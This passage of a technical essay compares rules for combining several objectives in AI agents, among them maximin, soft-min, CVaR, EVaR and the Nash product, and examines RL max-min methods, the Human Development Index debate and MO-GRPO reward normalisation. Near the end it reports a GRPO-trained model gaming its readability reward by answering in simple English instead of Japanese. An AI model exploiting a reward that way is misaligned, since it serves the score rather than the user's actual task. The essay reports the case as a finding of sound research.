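The main objection to maximin is that it still lets one objective dominate, namely whichever is worst served. Maximin ranks (1.01, 1.01, 1.01) above (1, 100, 100), even though the first option is nearly 99 points lower on each of two objectives and only a hundredth of a point higher on the other. Few people would accept that trade-off among goals they cared about.

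Soft-min with $b = 1$ scores the equal option at 1.01 and the other at about $1 + \ln 3$, or 2.1, which reverses maximin's choice. Any $b$ below about 110 does the same, so even a very close approximation of maximin avoids this absurd result. With $b = 1$, however, raising the two high scores from 100 to a million adds practically nothing, and (2.2, 2.2, 2.2) scores higher than (1, 1,000,000, 1,000,000). High scores elsewhere can make up for a lower minimum only if the gap between the minimums is less than $(\ln n)/b$.

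The generalised Gini welfare function has no such ceiling. It ranks the scores from lowest to highest and gives each rank a fixed weight, with larger weights for lower ranks, regardless of which objectives hold them. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it because the weights can be set to give the plain sum, maximin or anything in between. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, (1, 100, 100) scores 20.8 and wins easily. But with fixed weights, a small change in a weight can again make the chosen outcome jump. In the ten-hour example, a weight of 0.74 on the lower score gives (30, 0), while a weight of 0.76 gives (7.5, 7.5).

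A softened rule also leaves every objective some influence. If all scores lie within $M$ points of one another, soft-min's effective weights never fall below $e^{-bM}/n$. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for a method that trains an agent more often on the tasks it does worst. With two objectives 10 points apart, soft-min's bound is 18% for $b = 0.1$ but only about 0.002% for $b = 1$. The guarantee is therefore useful only if $bM$ is small.

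Calling the worst objective a "monopolist" overstates the problem when that objective responds to effort. In the ten-hour example, B has priority only until it catches up, and then A matters too. The monopoly becomes permanent if one objective stays at the bottom whatever the agent does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that maximin then amounts to pursuing that objective alone. They also prove that in every other case, no single reward based on the current state and action can rank all policies as maximin does.

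Suppose the agent has a third objective, C, which stays at 0 however much time it gets. Every split of the hours then has a minimum of 0, so maximin ranks working hard no higher than doing nothing. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst score, which leads to (7.5, 7.5, 0). Soft-min with $b = 1$ gives (8.3, 7.2, 0), because C's term is the same for every split and drops out of the comparison.

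A goal that responds very slightly causes more trouble than one that does not respond at all. If an hour on C yields 0.001 points, maximin spends all but about 50 seconds of the ten hours on it and ends with about 0.01 on each objective. Leximin does the same because there are no ties to break. The Nash product would give C a third of the hours. Soft-min with $b = 1$ gives it about 25 minutes and ends near (8.0, 6.9, 0.0004), which is by far the most sensible of these answers. But if C starts at −10, soft-min also spends all ten hours on it, as SFELLA did.

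A low score may also be a measurement error. Suppose B's gauge reads 5 points too low. The maximin agent balances the readings at 3.75 each, but the true scores are (3.75, 8.75), so the error halves the true minimum from 7.5 to 3.75. A gauge that reads 5 points too high does less harm, giving (11.25, 6.25). Neither error changes which option a plain weighted sum selects, because a constant offset changes every option's total equally. Under soft-min with $b = 1$, the low reading has exactly the same effect as a C-MORE constant of 5, so a faulty gauge gives an objective the same priority that a designer could give it deliberately.

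Random errors cause a similar problem when there are many objectives. Suppose ten objectives are all truly at 10 and each gauge has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest reading will average about 8.5, and the agent will work on the objective whose gauge happened to read lowest.

The worst case is a gauge for B that is stuck at zero. It then looks to the agent as if B cannot improve, so both leximin and soft-min move every hour to A. The true result is (30, 0), the same crowding out that these rules were supposed to prevent. No aggregation rule can replace checking the gauge, because a broken gauge gives the same readings as a goal that cannot improve, even though the two require opposite responses.

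### Training agents to raise their lowest score

In reinforcement learning, maximin has a practical difficulty as well. A learner can treat a weighted sum of rewards as one ordinary reward, but the minimum of several expected totals has no such shortcut. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found a way around this. They start from

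$$\max_\pi \min_k J_k(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $J_k(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of reward $k$. They then show that the best achievable minimum equals the lowest value that the best weighted sum can take as the weights vary. The learner can therefore search for those weights and use standard methods for the rest.

In the ten-hour example, with a weight of $w$ on A and $1 - w$ on B, the best weighted sum is the larger of $30w$ and $10(1 - w)$. It is lowest at $w = 0.25$, where it equals the maximin score of 7.5. But this is the tie point again, so the search finds the right weights and value but not the split that achieves that value.

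Park and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that repeatedly picks one of three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The correct weights are one half each. With these weights, an agent that maximises the weighted sum picks the same one of the first two actions every time, which leaves the other objective at 0. The maximin policy picks each of those two actions with equal probability and averages 1.5 on each objective, which is better than taking (1, 1) every time. To make the agent learn this policy, Park and colleagues add a small bonus for entropy, which measures how random the agent's choices are. In this example, the learned policy approaches the maximin policy as the bonus shrinks.

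Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current weights and adjusting the weights. It decides how to adjust them by copying the agent's value network several times, training each copy briefly under slightly different weights and fitting a straight line to the results.

In one test, an agent collected items in a four-room maze that held one item of the first type and three of the second. The max-min agent averaged 0.96 items of the first type and 2.88 of the second, close to the maximum. An agent that maximised the average reward got 0.76 and 2.56. An older method, MDQN, put the minimum inside each learning step and got 0.64 and 0.60, because early in training the minimum stayed at zero until the agent happened to collect both types. One policy can collect everything, so the objectives have no lasting conflict, and the test is evidence about learning methods more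 than about aggregation rules.

Their traffic experiment did involve a conflict. The agent controlled the lights at a junction with heavier traffic from the north and south, and each direction's score was negative, in proportion to its cars' waiting time. The worst direction scored −1,455 under the max-min method, −1,837 under MDQN and −2,397 under the average. The learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. A cap of 0.4 on every weight would have ruled out this combination.

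*Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) extends this line of work to include limits. It maximises the lowest objective subject to thresholds on other quantities, such as power use. The learner now has separate weights for the objectives and the thresholds. The objectives' weights add up to 1, while the thresholds' weights can be any non-negative numbers. Each update takes less weight from low-scoring objectives, so their share grows, and the thresholds' weights rise and fall as in the Lagrangian method.

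The first test used small random problems whose exact answers a computer could calculate. The method's average error was 0.004, compared with 0.325 without the thresholds and 0.657 when the agent kept the thresholds but maximised the average.

Three larger simulations followed. In the first, an agent heated and cooled a building with 23 zones. The objectives were comfort on the bottom, middle and top floors, and power use had to stay below 180. In the second, a legged robot tried to move fast along two axes, one of them slowed by friction, with energy limited to 50. The third simulated a junction with 16 lanes. The objectives were waiting times, and carbon dioxide emissions could not exceed 70,000.

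The five baselines were random actions, maximising the average, maximising the average under the threshold, the 2024 max-min method, and ARAM, a 2025 max-min method that treats the problem as a two-player game. The table gives means over five runs. Higher worst scores are better, and waiting times count as negative.

| Method | Building: power (limit 180) | Building: worst comfort | Robot: energy (limit 50) | Robot: worst axis | Traffic: CO₂ (limit 70,000) | Traffic: worst lane |
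|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 227.8 | 433.9 | 146.5 | 48.2 | 82,698 | −27,523 |
| Average | 203.7 | 641.5 | 275.3 | 98.8 | 77,757 | −20,434 |
| Average with threshold | 171.4 | 620.9 | 47.8 | 83.0 | 67,887 | −27,830 |
| Max-min, 2024 | 202.1 | 653.6 | 111.7 | 92.7 | 73,162 | −21,527 |
| ARAM | 276.9 | 664.3 | 620.7 | 101.3 | 88,748 | −19,700 |
| Max-min with threshold, 2026 | 178.7 | 639.8 | 28.3 | 92.2 | 69,147 | −25,229 |

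Only the two methods with thresholds stayed within the limits. Of these, the max-min method did better for the worst objective every time, by 3% in the building, 11% for the robot and 9% at the junction. Part of the gain in the building may come from using more of the permitted power. Switching off only the updates to the objectives' weights gives a cleaner comparison. Worst comfort then falls from 639.8 to 626.7 at almost the same power, so adapting the weights raised it by about 2%.

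Without thresholds, the advantage of maximin is less clear. ARAM had the highest worst-objective score in all three tasks, but it also used the most power and energy and produced the most emissions. The agent that maximised the average beat the 2024 max-min method on the worst objective for both the robot and the junction, though it also consumed or emitted more. When learning is imperfect, training an agent to maximise its worst score does not guarantee that the score will be higher.

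Each task's objectives were also of the same kind: comfort on different floors, speed along different axes, or waiting time in different lanes. Park and colleagues say they designed the framework for homogeneous objectives. The case for maximin is strongest where goals have no agreed exchange rate, as with the drone's battery and its distance from people, and these experiments do not test such goals.

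The 2026 paper identifies two sources of inexactness in earlier methods. Some maximise a lower bound on the max-min objective instead of the objective itself, so they can settle on the wrong policy. The 2024 method finds its direction by sampling nearby weights, which in effect replaces the true function with a smoothed version that lies above it, and requires many copies of the network. The newer method calculates the direction with an exact formula, in which the effect of changing a weight equals the current policy's expected total on that objective. In the building, this reduced training time from 48.6 to 18.4 seconds per episode.

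The formula is exact only for the problem with the entropy bonus, and in large tasks a neural network has to estimate the expected totals. The size of the bonus also matters. In the building, an entropy coefficient of 0.05 produced the results in the table. Cutting it to 0.01 lowered worst comfort to 563.6 and raised power use to 269.8, far over the limit, even though a smaller coefficient should in theory bring the problem closer to true maximin.

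## The case for averaging the worst-served few: CVaR across objectives

Maximin counts only the lowest score, so one faulty measurement or one unachievable goal can determine the result. A natural remedy is to average the few lowest scores. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, does this for the possible outcomes of a gamble.

Suppose an investment has 100 equally likely results. Its expected return is the average of all 100, its worst case is the single worst result, and its CVaR with a tail fraction of 5% is the average of the five worst. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe CVaR as a gold standard in banking regulation.

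Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, apply CVaR to a simulated robot moving among moving obstacles. For each possible command, their planner simulates many futures, averages the risk over the riskiest of them and subtracts a multiple of this from the average progress. The robot reached its goal in all 60 runs of one test. A version that averaged the risk over all the futures failed once, so focusing on the tail made little difference there. A separate safety filter mattered far more, since the CVaR planner succeeded in only 18% of runs without it.

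CVaR across objectives applies the same kind of average to goals. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, and average the lowest fraction $t$. If $tn$ is a whole number $k$, this is

$$C_t(s) = \frac{s_{(1)} + \dots + s_{(k)}}{k}.$$

For scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, CVaR with a tail fraction of $t = 0.4$ averages the lowest two scores and gives 3. At $t = 0.5$, the tail covers two and a half objectives, so the third-lowest score counts half as much as each of the two below it, and the average is 3.6. With $n$ objectives, CVaR is the plain average at $t = 1$ and maximin when $t$ is $1/n$ or below.

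### Outcomes, objectives or weights

An agent that applies CVaR to random outcomes guards against bad luck, but it may still neglect a goal. The ten-hour example involves no chance, so this use of CVaR changes nothing there, and an agent with equal weights still ends at (30, 0). (The figures for A, B and C are again invented.) CVaR across objectives instead compares the two scores to find the worse one. A designer can use both methods. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) summarises each unit's random losses with one risk measure, then combines the results with another.

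Researchers also take CVaR over possible weight vectors. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a single agent to follow whatever weights a user supplies. They tested it on 500 random weight vectors, calculating the agent's weighted sum for each and averaging the lowest tenth. On two simulated robots that trade speed against energy, their method scored 7,124 and 2,304, compared with 6,276 and 1,547 for the best competing method on each.

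Those figures measure how well the agent serves users with hard-to-satisfy weights, but not whether it neglects an objective. In the ten-hour example, suppose A's weight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and B gets the rest. An agent that always maximises the weighted sum ends at (30, 0) or (0, 10), yet that sum averages about 7.9 over the worst tenth of weights. An agent that always chooses the balanced outcome (7.5, 7.5) averages only 7.5.

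### An opponent who chooses the weights

CVaR across objectives has a close connection to weight caps. Imagine an opponent who sees the agent's scores and then picks weights to make the weighted sum as low as possible. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If no weight may exceed $1/(tn)$, the lowest total the opponent can reach is exactly CVaR:

$$C_t(s) = \min_q \sum_i q_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i q_i = 1, \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{tn}.$$

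The opponent lowers the total by moving weight from a higher score to a lower one, so its best plan is to put as much weight as the cap allows on the lowest score, then on the next lowest, until the weights add up to 1. With five objectives and $t = 0.4$, the cap is 0.5, so the lowest two scores get half the weight each. With $t = 0.5$, the cap is 0.4 and the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which again gives 3.6 for the scores above.

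Godbout and Durand give the version for random outcomes, in which the opponent can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/t$, where $t$ is the tail fraction. Treating each of the $n$ objectives as an outcome with probability $1/n$ caps its weight at $1/(tn)$. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2024) places CVaR among the rules that take the lowest expected value over a permitted set of probability distributions. If the set includes every probability distribution, the result is the worst case, which for objectives is maximin, because an opponent without a cap puts all the weight on the lowest score.

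Soft-min also leaves the weights uncapped, but it charges the opponent for departing from equal weights:

$$S_b(s) = \min_q \left[\sum_i q_i s_i + \frac{1}{b}\sum_i q_i \ln(n q_i)\right].$$

The second sum measures how far the weights are from equal. It is zero for equal weights and $\ln n$ when one objective has all the weight. At the minimum, the bracket must have the same derivative with respect to every $q_i$, which makes each $q_i$ proportional to $e^{-b s_i}$. These are soft-min's effective weights, and with them $s_i + \ln(n q_i)/b$ has the same value for every objective. That value is the soft-min. It exceeds the smallest $s_i$ by at most $(\ln n)/b$, because that is the largest possible penalty for unequal weights.

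Entropic value at risk (EVaR) limits the departure from equal weights to at most $\ln(1/t)$ instead of penalizing it. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) lists EVaR among the measures that take the worst case over a ball of distributions around the original one. Weights that respect CVaR's cap stay within EVaR's limit, because $n q_i \le 1/t$ for every objective. EVaR therefore takes the worst case over a set of weights that includes all those CVaR allows, so for the same $t$ it is at least as cautious.

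| Rule | What the opponent may do |
|---|---|
| Plain average | Use equal weights only |
| CVaR | Use any weights up to $1/(tn)$ |
| EVaR | Depart from equal weights by at most $\ln(1/t)$ in total |
| Soft-min | Use any weights, at a charge for departing from equal ones |
| Maximin | Use any weights |

An ordinary weight cap limits the weights a designer can set before the agent acts. CVaR assigns weights once the scores are known, and its cap limits how much weight the worst-served goal can receive, so loosening the cap gives that goal more protection.

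### The jump at 0.75

Let $h$ be the hours spent on A, since $t$ now stands for the tail fraction, and let $c$ be the opponent's cap. If A gets at least 2.5 hours, B has the lower score, so the opponent gives B a weight of $c$. The total is

$$c(10 - h) + (1 - c)\,3h = 10c + (3 - 4c)\,h.$$

This is a straight line in $h$. If $c$ is below 0.75, the line rises and the agent puts all ten hours into A. If $c$ is above 0.75, the line falls and the agent goes back to 2.5 hours, where the scores are equal. With two objectives, $c = 1/(2t)$, so the agent switches at a tail fraction of two-thirds.

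| Tail fraction | Opponent's cap | Score vector (A, B) | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (30, 0) | 15 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | (30, 0) | 11.25 |
| Two-thirds | 0.75 | Any split with at least 2.5 hours on A | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | (7.5, 7.5) | 7.5 |
| 0.5 or less | No limit | (7.5, 7.5) | 7.5 |

Like the generalised Gini function, CVaR can therefore switch as abruptly as a capped sum, and an agent that averages the worst 80% of its objectives leaves B with nothing. CVaR never makes (15, 5) the only best choice, just one of the tied options. EVaR jumps in the same way at a tail fraction of about 0.88, because with two objectives its allowance also sets a maximum weight.

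Two objectives are a harsh test of CVaR, because the tail can contain only the lower score and some share of the higher one. With three objectives, CVaR can lead an agent to abandon the worst-served one, even though the rule is meant to help it. Suppose the agent has 10 hours, and each hour yields 3 points of A, 2 of B or 1 of C. Maximin gives each objective 5.45. CVaR with a tail fraction of two-thirds averages the lowest two scores, so it rates that allocation 5.45 and rates (12, 12, 0) higher, at 6. This happens because CVaR adds the scores in the tail with equal weight, so a point gained by the second-worst objective makes up for a point lost by the worst.

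The same property helps when extra time barely improves a goal. In the earlier example where maximin spent almost all its time on such a goal, C, CVaR with a tail fraction of two-thirds gives (7.5, 7.5, 0). The split of hours stays the same even if C starts at −10, where soft-min with $b = 1$ and SFELLA both spent all ten hours on C. CVaR thus provides the triage that Pihlakas wanted without a separate rule. But it ignores what C represents, so it would drop a safety goal as readily as any other.

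### Ordered weighted averages

CVaR and the generalised Gini function are both ordered weighted averages, which attach fixed weights to ranks instead of objectives. CVaR spreads the weight over the lowest few ranks.

An ordered weighted average is a mixture of CVaRs with different tail fractions if its weights never increase from a lower score to a higher one. The Gini weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 from the earlier example amount to 70% maximin and 30% plain average.

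CVaR ignores every objective outside the tail. At a tail fraction of two-thirds, (2, 3, 5) and (2, 3, 500) both score 2.5, so the agent might pick the first even though it is not Pareto-optimal. Mixing in a small share of the plain average fixes this by making the agent prefer the second.

### Axioms borrowed from finance

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, offer a more principled argument for CVaR. They study programs that learn to make predictions about people, such as who will repay a loan, and might make larger errors for one group than for another. Each group has an average loss, and a rule must combine these into one number for the program to minimise. They propose seven axioms for the rule:

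- **Convexity:** a mixture of two sets of losses rates no worse than the same mixture of their ratings.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every loss doubles the result.
- **Monotonicity:** the result never rises when no group's loss rises.
- **Lower semicontinuity:** a technical condition that avoids trouble with limits.
- **Translation invariance:** adding the same amount to every loss adds that amount to the result.
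- **Aversity:** unequal losses rate worse than equal losses with the same average.
- **Law invariance:** only the distribution of losses matters, not which group bears which loss.

In finance, a risk measure with the first five properties is called "coherent". Convexity and homogeneity together mean that the risk of two positions combined is never more than the sum of their separate risks. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) gives an example in which two positions each have a CVaR, or average loss in the worst 5% of cases, of 800. Held together, they have a CVaR of 1,000, which is less than the sum of 1,600.

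CVaR satisfies all seven axioms for any tail fraction strictly between 0 and 1. Maximin, which for losses means minimising the largest loss, also satisfies all seven, so the axioms give no reason to prefer one to the other. They exclude the plain average because it fails aversity. Soft-min with a fixed $b$ fails homogeneity, which Williamson and Menon call desirable but not essential.

Aversity and law invariance are easier to defend for groups of people than for goals. A dam's operators have no particular reason to want equal scores for power and flood safety, and they care a great deal which is low. Williamson and Menon, however, allow unequal starting weights for the groups. In the opponent's version, the cap on each objective is then its starting weight divided by $t$, so a designer can let a safety goal dominate more than other goals.

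They tested the method on a synthetic dataset and on the Adult dataset, with gender as the sensitive feature, using 100 random splits into training and test data. As the tail narrowed, accuracy fell, and the rates at which the program correctly identified positive cases in each group generally moved closer together. The results were competitive with those of an earlier fairness method. But with only two groups, the tail fraction only sets the weight of the worse-off one, as in the ten-hour example, so the test provides little evidence about averaging several groups.

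### A power plant with ten stakeholders

In *Resolving Conflicts Among Stakeholders in Real-Time Operations*, Dowling and Zavala apply CVaR and EVaR to a planning problem with more parties. A plant produces heat and electricity for its own site and can sell spare power in a day-ahead market and a real-time market. The three objectives are the revenue from each market and the cost of fuel.

Ten hypothetical stakeholders weight these objectives differently. One discounts day-ahead revenue by 20% and real-time revenue by 50%, because prices there are more volatile. Each stakeholder's dissatisfaction with a plan is how much worse it scores, under their own weights, than the plan they would have chosen alone. The planner then minimises the CVaR or EVaR of the ten dissatisfactions, which applies the risk measure across weight vectors, one for each stakeholder.

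Every stakeholder was 96–99% satisfied with the compromise plans. When one stakeholder decided alone, two of the others were only 77–78% satisfied. These results clearly support compromise, but they support CVaR less clearly, because one of the compromise plans simply minimises average dissatisfaction.

As the tail narrowed, the gap between the most and least satisfied stakeholders shrank under EVaR but not under CVaR. Dowling and Zavala attribute this to EVaR's greater emphasis on extreme dissatisfaction. The two measures differ only at intermediate tail fractions, because both become the plain average at one end of the range and the worst case at the other. At a tail fraction of one half, the plans were almost the same, with fuel costs of \$3,340 under CVaR and \$3,370 under EVaR.

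They also prove that both measures yield Pareto-optimal plans if every stakeholder gives some weight to every objective, because any Pareto improvement then benefits all ten stakeholders. CVaR across objectives is like having stakeholders who each care about only one objective, so the proof does not cover it, and ties like the one between (2, 3, 5) and (2, 3, 500) can occur.

### One bad score and the choice of tail

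The best reason to prefer CVaR to maximin is that it depends less on any single score. Under CVaR, no objective's weight can exceed $1/(tn)$, so an error in one score can change the result by at most that fraction of the error. If an agent has ten objectives and one score is 5 points too low, the maximin result can fall by up to 5 points, but the average of the worst three can fall by at most 1.7.

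Averaging also reduces the damage from random errors. In the earlier example of ten equal objectives with noisy gauges, the three lowest readings average about 8.9, compared with 8.5 for the lowest alone, and the agent divides its attention among three goals instead of one.

A similar argument applies to testing. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) considers programs that must treat many groups fairly, such as every combination of age, sex and race. Checking every group can require an infeasible amount of data, so the paper proposes a CVaR-based standard that needs fewer samples but gives a weaker guarantee. Averaging the worst-served objectives also weakens the guarantee, because it dilutes a real drop as much as a false reading. If one of ten goals truly falls by 5 points, the average of the worst three may fall by only 1.7.

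None of the seven axioms determines the tail fraction, so the designer still has to choose it. Williamson and Menon treat it as a tuning parameter. In the ten-hour example, raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 reduces B from 7.5 points to zero, so a designer who picks a round number without working through the options may cause the crowding out that the rule was meant to prevent.

The right fraction also depends on how the designer lists the goals. With a tail fraction of 0.5, the ten-hour agent chooses (7.5, 7.5). If the designer lists A twice, perhaps because two measures track the same thing, there are three goals and the cap on each one's weight falls from 1 to two-thirds. The agent then puts all ten hours into A, because scores of 30, 30 and 0 have a CVaR of 10, compared with 7.5 for the balanced split. Starting weights of a quarter for each copy of A and a half for B restore the balanced result,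 but the designer has to notice the duplication first. Maximin doesn't need this correction because repeating a goal never changes the lowest score.

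## Does the protection depend on units and zero points?

Listing A twice changed what CVaR selected, although the agent's situation was the same. Changing an objective's units or zero point can also change what a rule selects. A designer might count B in hundredths of a point, or start B's scale at a different level, and neither change affects what an hour of work achieves. If the chosen split changes anyway, the protection came partly from the choice of scale.

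The table applies both changes to the ten-hour example. The designer's own numbers (weights, caps, thresholds and tail fractions) stay as they were, and the results are converted back to the original points. (All figures for A and B are again invented.)

| Rule | Original result | B in hundredths | 5 added to every B score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights, cap of 0.6 | (30, 0) | (0, 10) | (30, 0) | An hour on B now adds 100 against A's 3; an added constant raises every total equally |
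| Threshold of 5 for B | (15, 5) | (29.85, 0.05) | (30, 0) | The number 5 now stands for 0.05 points, or for none |
| Sum of logarithms | (15, 5) | (15, 5) | (22.5, 2.5) | $\ln(100B) = \ln 100 + \ln B$, but $\ln(B+5)$ is flatter than $\ln B$ |
| Sum of exponentials (ELA) | (8.3, 7.2) | (29.0, 0.3) | (12.1, 6.0) | $100B$ reaches the ceiling almost at once; $e^{-(B+5)} = e^{-5}e^{-B}$ divides B's weight by 148 |
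| Nash product | (15, 5) | (15, 5) | (22.5, 2.5) | Every product grows a hundredfold, but $3t(15-t)$ peaks at 7.5 hours |
| Maximin | (7.5, 7.5) | (29.1, 0.3) | (11.25, 6.25) | The scores are now equal where $3t = 100(10-t)$, or where $3t = 15-t$ |
| Soft-min, $b = 1$ | (8.3, 7.2) | (29.0, 0.3) | (12.1, 6.0) | It ranks certain results as ELA does |
| CVaR, tail fraction 0.6 | (7.5, 7.5) | (0, 10) | (11.25, 6.25) | In hundredths, (0, 1,000) has a CVaR of 167 and the balanced split 29; with 5 added, it balances the scores as maximin does |

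None of the eight rules keeps its choice under both a change of units and a change of zero point. Strict priority, which is not one of the eight, does keep its choice, because it depends only on which option has more of the top objective.

Measuring B in hundredths inflates its score. Under maximin, B then gets less time, just as it did when its weight was raised. Under CVaR, B gets more time, because the inflated score counts for a sixth of the total and is large enough to make up for a zero on A.

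Xu and colleagues say the Nash product is scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying all the utilities by the same constant changes nothing. This is a weak test that the weighted sum, maximin and CVaR also pass. Soft-min fails it, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as raising $b$ from 1 to 10. Unlike the other rules, the Nash product also lets each score have its own unit.

The product's weakness is that its choice depends on the zero point. Adding 5 to both scores moves that choice from (15, 5) to (20, 3.3), but leaves the choices of maximin, soft-min and CVaR unchanged. The shifted logarithm $\ln(1+x)$, which SFELLA uses for gains, depends on the units too, which the product does not. Measuring B in hundreds of points moves the shifted logarithm's choice from (16, 4.7) to (30, 0).

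### What a weight cap limits

A weight's effect depends on the unit of the score it multiplies, since $w s = (w/10)(10s)$. Suppose both weights are 1 and a designer cuts A's to 0.1. The agent moves all ten hours to B. If someone then reports A in tenths of a point, A's term in the sum returns to what it was before the cut, and the agent moves all ten hours back to A.

A cap fails in the same way. With A's weight capped at 0.2 and B's at 0.8, the agent ends at (0, 10). If A is measured in tenths of a unit instead, the agent ends at (30, 0), even though an auditor would still find the cap satisfied.

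Thresholds are more robust, although the table shows one failing. A designer who changes B's unit can restate a threshold of "5 points" as "500 hundredths", and a change in A's unit requires no correction. A cap on one weight's share depends on the units of every objective in the sum, so a designer who changes any of those units has to recalculate the cap.

Fixing the scales gives the cap a definite meaning. If each score runs from 0 for no work to 1 for ten hours of work, A and B gain equally from an hour, and the tie point for A's weight moves from 0.25 to 0.5. A cap below 0.5 then prevents A from winning when the two compete for all the available time.

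Weights learned from people's choices can also depend on units. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025), users compared pairs of explanations for a step in a puzzle such as a Sudoku. The system scores each explanation by weighting quantities such as the number of facts and constraints it uses. After each comparison, it changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the two explanations on that quantity. If one quantity is measured in units ten times smaller, its values are ten times larger. Its weight then changes ten times as much and multiplies a value ten times as large, so its influence on the score grows a hundredfold. Foschini and colleagues rescale the quantities during learning for this reason.

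### The Human Development Index

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) faced the choice between adding and multiplying in public. Its Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income, each converted to a score between a lower and an upper bound. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives the two formulas. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores,

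$$H_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(I_{LE} + I_S + I_Y),$$

and since then it has been their geometric mean,

$$H_{\text{new}} = I_{LE}^{1/3}\, I_S^{1/3}\, I_Y^{1/3}.$$

The second formula is a Nash product with equal weights. The change was meant to drop the assumption that the components are perfect substitutes, under which a country could offset any loss in one score with an equal gain in another.

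The change also stopped one arbitrary choice, the upper bound for income, from affecting the ranking. Raising that bound shrinks every country's income score by the same proportion. This lowered the effective weight of income in the old index, but in the new one it only multiplies every country's total by the same factor.

But Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objected that the new index had greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would not realise it. The index also valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

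The first complaint follows from how the geometric mean trades one score against another. To keep the mean constant, a small fall in the life expectancy score must be offset by a rise in the income score $I_Y/I_{LE}$ times as large. If a poor country scores 0.5 for life expectancy and 0.1 for income, a fall of 0.01 in the first needs a rise of only 0.002 in the second. In a rich country with scores of 0.95 and 0.9, it needs about 0.0095. Under the arithmetic mean, both countries would need 0.01. The geometric mean gives more effective weight to the lowest score, as its supporters intend. In the poor country that score is income, so a small rise in it can offset the loss of a year of life.

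The percentage by which a given improvement raises a score depends on the scale's zero point. Suppose a country's life expectancy is 50 years. If the scale starts at 20 years, one more year raises the score by 3.3%. If it starts at 0, the same year raises it by 2%. Measuring life expectancy in months instead of years changes neither percentage.

VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* criticizes the reports behind the index for never having explicitly discussed the index's exchange rates. It also notes that critics had already found that the old formula placed a low value on longevity in poor countries.

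Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi drew on Ravallion's work to argue that the new formula made Africa look much worse than it should. Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that the method should be judged on whether it made sense, not on whether it flattered any region. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) responded by holding the data fixed and changing only the type of mean. Countries with low scores dropped considerably, and a disproportionate number of them were in sub-Saharan Africa. Rodríguez was right that the method has to make sense, but it can hardly be sound if nobody will defend its exchange rates.

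Later work partly supports both sides. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* compared the new index with alternatives that Ravallion had proposed, based on Chakravarty's work. The methods mostly ranked countries the same way, and where they differed, the paper judged the 2010 index arguably closer to what the HDI is meant to measure. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* found that the Chakravarty indices clearly had more sensible trade-offs, but that the HDI ranked countries more sensibly.

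Trade-offs matter more when an agent maximises an index than when the index is only used for ranking, so a rule can produce reasonable rankings for years and still be bad to optimise. The HDI ranks existing countries, and few of them sit where its exchange rates are most extreme. A government that set out to maximise the HDI would look for those extremes, and could let life expectancy fall in return for a little growth.

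### Putting several rewards on one scale

Developers face the problem of units whenever they train a language model on more than one reward. In a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a program scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that answer.

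The usual practice with several rewards is to add them up and then normalise the sum. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives more influence to rewards with larger standard deviations. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is that reward's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the second reward dominates the training even though the designer gave both the same weight.

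MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. If two rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 0.71 with the sum. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying any reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change how the method ranks the answers. None of the eight rules in the table is invariant to both changes.

The MO-GRPO paper tested the method on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Training a Llama model with plain GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model answered in simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge model rated the GRPO model's translations better than the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO.

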